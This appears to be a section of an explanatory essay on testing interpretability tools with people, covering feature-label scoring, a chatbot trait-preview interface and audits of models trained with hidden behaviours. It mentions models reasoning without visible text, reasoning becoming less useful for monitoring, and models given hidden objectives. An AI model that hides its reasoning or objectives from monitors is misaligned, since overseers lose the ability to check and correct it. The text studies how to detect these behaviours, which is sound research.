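This may be happening more often. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

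A human test of a language model's visible reasoning has to distinguish what the text leaves out from what the reader misses. A bank that uses a language model to decide on applications could change only the postcode on some of them. Where the decision changes, the bank knows that the postcode mattered. It could then show auditors the reasoning from these cases, mixed with cases where the postcode made no difference, and ask whether the postcode affected each decision.

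Suppose the reasoning mentions the postcode in 30 of the 100 cases where it mattered, and the auditors notice it in 27 of those 30. They read well, but their overall detection rate is only 27%, mainly because the reasoning omits the postcode in the other 70 cases. Someone who saw only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the auditors need training. The share of cases in which the reasoning mentions the postcode, 30 out of 100, measures faithfulness, and the bank can calculate it without any participants.

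### Labels for internal activity

Researchers can examine a model's internal values to find out what its text leaves out. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those values down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. One feature might become active on text about late payments.

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a label such as "late payments". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how Anthropic scores these labels. A language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the feature's real activity. This is much like a forward simulation in which the participant is a language model that predicts the activity of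 a single feature.

*C²R* (2026) checked whether people would make similar predictions to a language model. Three people with high-school-level English did the same task as GPT-5-mini on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores were less similar, with a correlation of 0.74. A high match rate can be easy to reach if most passages don't activate the feature, because two raters who usually answer "no" will usually agree.

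*From Input to Output* (2026) had two researchers who had worked with sparse autoencoders independently rate the interpretations of 40 features, without seeing the automated scores. The automated pass-or-fail verdict matched each researcher's on at least 37 of the 40 features (more than 92%). But the researchers rated how plausible each interpretation was, and a plausible interpretation can be wrong about when the feature is active.

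*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features fail to activate on text that should activate them. A language model wrote new passages that should have activated a feature, and the researchers collected 62 that did not. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, judged 79% of these indistinguishable from passages that really did activate the feature. They gave the same verdict on 83% of the real ones. So in most of these cases, the feature had failed to activate on a suitable passage. An investigator who used such a feature to search for "late payments" would overlook some of them, even if the label accurately described the passages the feature did find.

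Agreement between people and language models also doesn't show that the automated test is sound. In one version of the test, a language model is given passages with some words marked and judges whether those words fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of this test on 500 features of the small language model GPT-2. In 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature, the strongest activity was on the middle token (a word or part of a word). A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, scored 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5. The language models, which were given the label, averaged 0.838.

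The runs did not store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. When he placed the marks at random in the passages that didn't activate the feature, the rule scored 0.880 and did not beat the language models significantly more often than it lost. But another rule, which counted the marks and ignored their positions, scored 0.969. Only a few passages could show whether the language models had used the middle-word shortcut, and those gave little sign that they had. The labels may therefore be good, but a high score on this test is poor evidence that they are.

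Chen's remedy is similar to using a placebo explanation. He removed the position clue and gave the scoring model either the right label or one that belonged to another feature. Across 49 features, the correlation between the model's predictions and the real activity was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones, so the right labels contained information. Researchers who use human raters could also give some raters shuffled labels.

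### Previewing a chatbot's traits

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab had members of the public try a tool based on a language model's internals. Participants wrote instructions for their own chatbot, and the interface predicted its personality before they talked to it. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn describes the method as "something like a brain scan for AI".

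The team had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate and to be detached. They averaged the model's internal values for each kind of reply and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, **b**, that points in the direction of empathy. When a user writes instructions for a chatbot, the interface takes the model's internal values at the end of those instructions, **a**, and calculates how far they go in that direction:

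score = (**a** · **b**) ÷ ‖**b**‖

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. If each list had only two numbers, say **a** = (2, 1) and **b** = (6, 8), the score would be (12 + 8) ÷ 10 = 2. The interface rescales the scores and draws them as a wheel of 16 traits, including honest, funny and sycophantic (too eager to please).

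Eighty people recruited online each designed a chatbot for emotional support, predicted its traits and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Forty-two of them saw the wheel before they started talking. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

| Measure | With the wheel | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |
| Versions of the instructions written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
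| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |

Only the difference in trust was significant (p = 0.042), and this is weak evidence because the increase in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups. The wheel did not significantly change the personalities of the finished chatbots or people's confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour. But people who saw the wheel rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, so a developer who had only the ratings would have thought the interface was a success.

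Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse, and see this as a reason to build such tools. People expected their chatbots to be more honest and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the interface predicted. But the team compared people's predictions with the interface's scores, not with how the chatbots behaved, so people may sometimes have been right where the two disagreed. In a check on artificial instructions, the intended level of a trait explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

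The experiment also did not test whether the wheel made people better at predicting. Everyone predicted the traits before the wheel appeared, and afterwards the team asked only how well people *thought* they could predict. A stronger test would have both groups predict the chatbot's replies in new situations, then compare those predictions with its actual replies.

### When the user is a safety researcher

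The Media Lab result provides little evidence on whether internal tools help specialists, the intended users of most such tools. For example, a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned to hide a behaviour has to pick out the suspicious labels from thousands and run further experiments to check.

Lay people can still test whether a label is clear. The participants in *C²R* needed only ordinary English to use a label, and if lay people can't tell which passages "late payments" covers, a specialist may also misread it. But success with single labels doesn't show that a researcher can find the few labels that matter. Purely scientific research on model internals may need no human test, but if people use a tool to decide whether a model is safe, its makers should test whether it helps them decide.

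A realistic test is an audit, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it. In 2025, teams of researchers searched a language model for a hidden objective in this way. The organisers know what the behaviour is, so they can count how often auditors find it instead of asking them whether a tool seemed useful. However, an audit with only a few teams can show that skilled people can find the behaviour, but not how much any one tool helped.

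Sometimes a program does part of the user's work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the individual neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. They chose neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Whether an agent can pick the right neurons can be tested without people, but a human test is needed if a person has to act on the agent's findings, since she may accept a convincing false alarm.

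The companies that build these tools have become more interested in practical results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say their team at Google DeepMind has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey reports that Anthropic has shifted similarly and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

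For Natural Language Autoencoders, one of its newer methods, Anthropic trained Claude to describe its own internal activity in readable text. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to do some of the monitoring of its models, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Like any other explanation a language model writes, these descriptions can be fluent but wrong, so researchers first have to check that they match the internal activity.

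A laboratory could test whether such a tool helps by preparing several models with hidden behaviours and several without, then asking safety researchers to identify which models have them and describe each hidden behaviour. Including the clean models would reveal false alarms. Because these researchers are scarce, each should audit some models with the tool and others without it.
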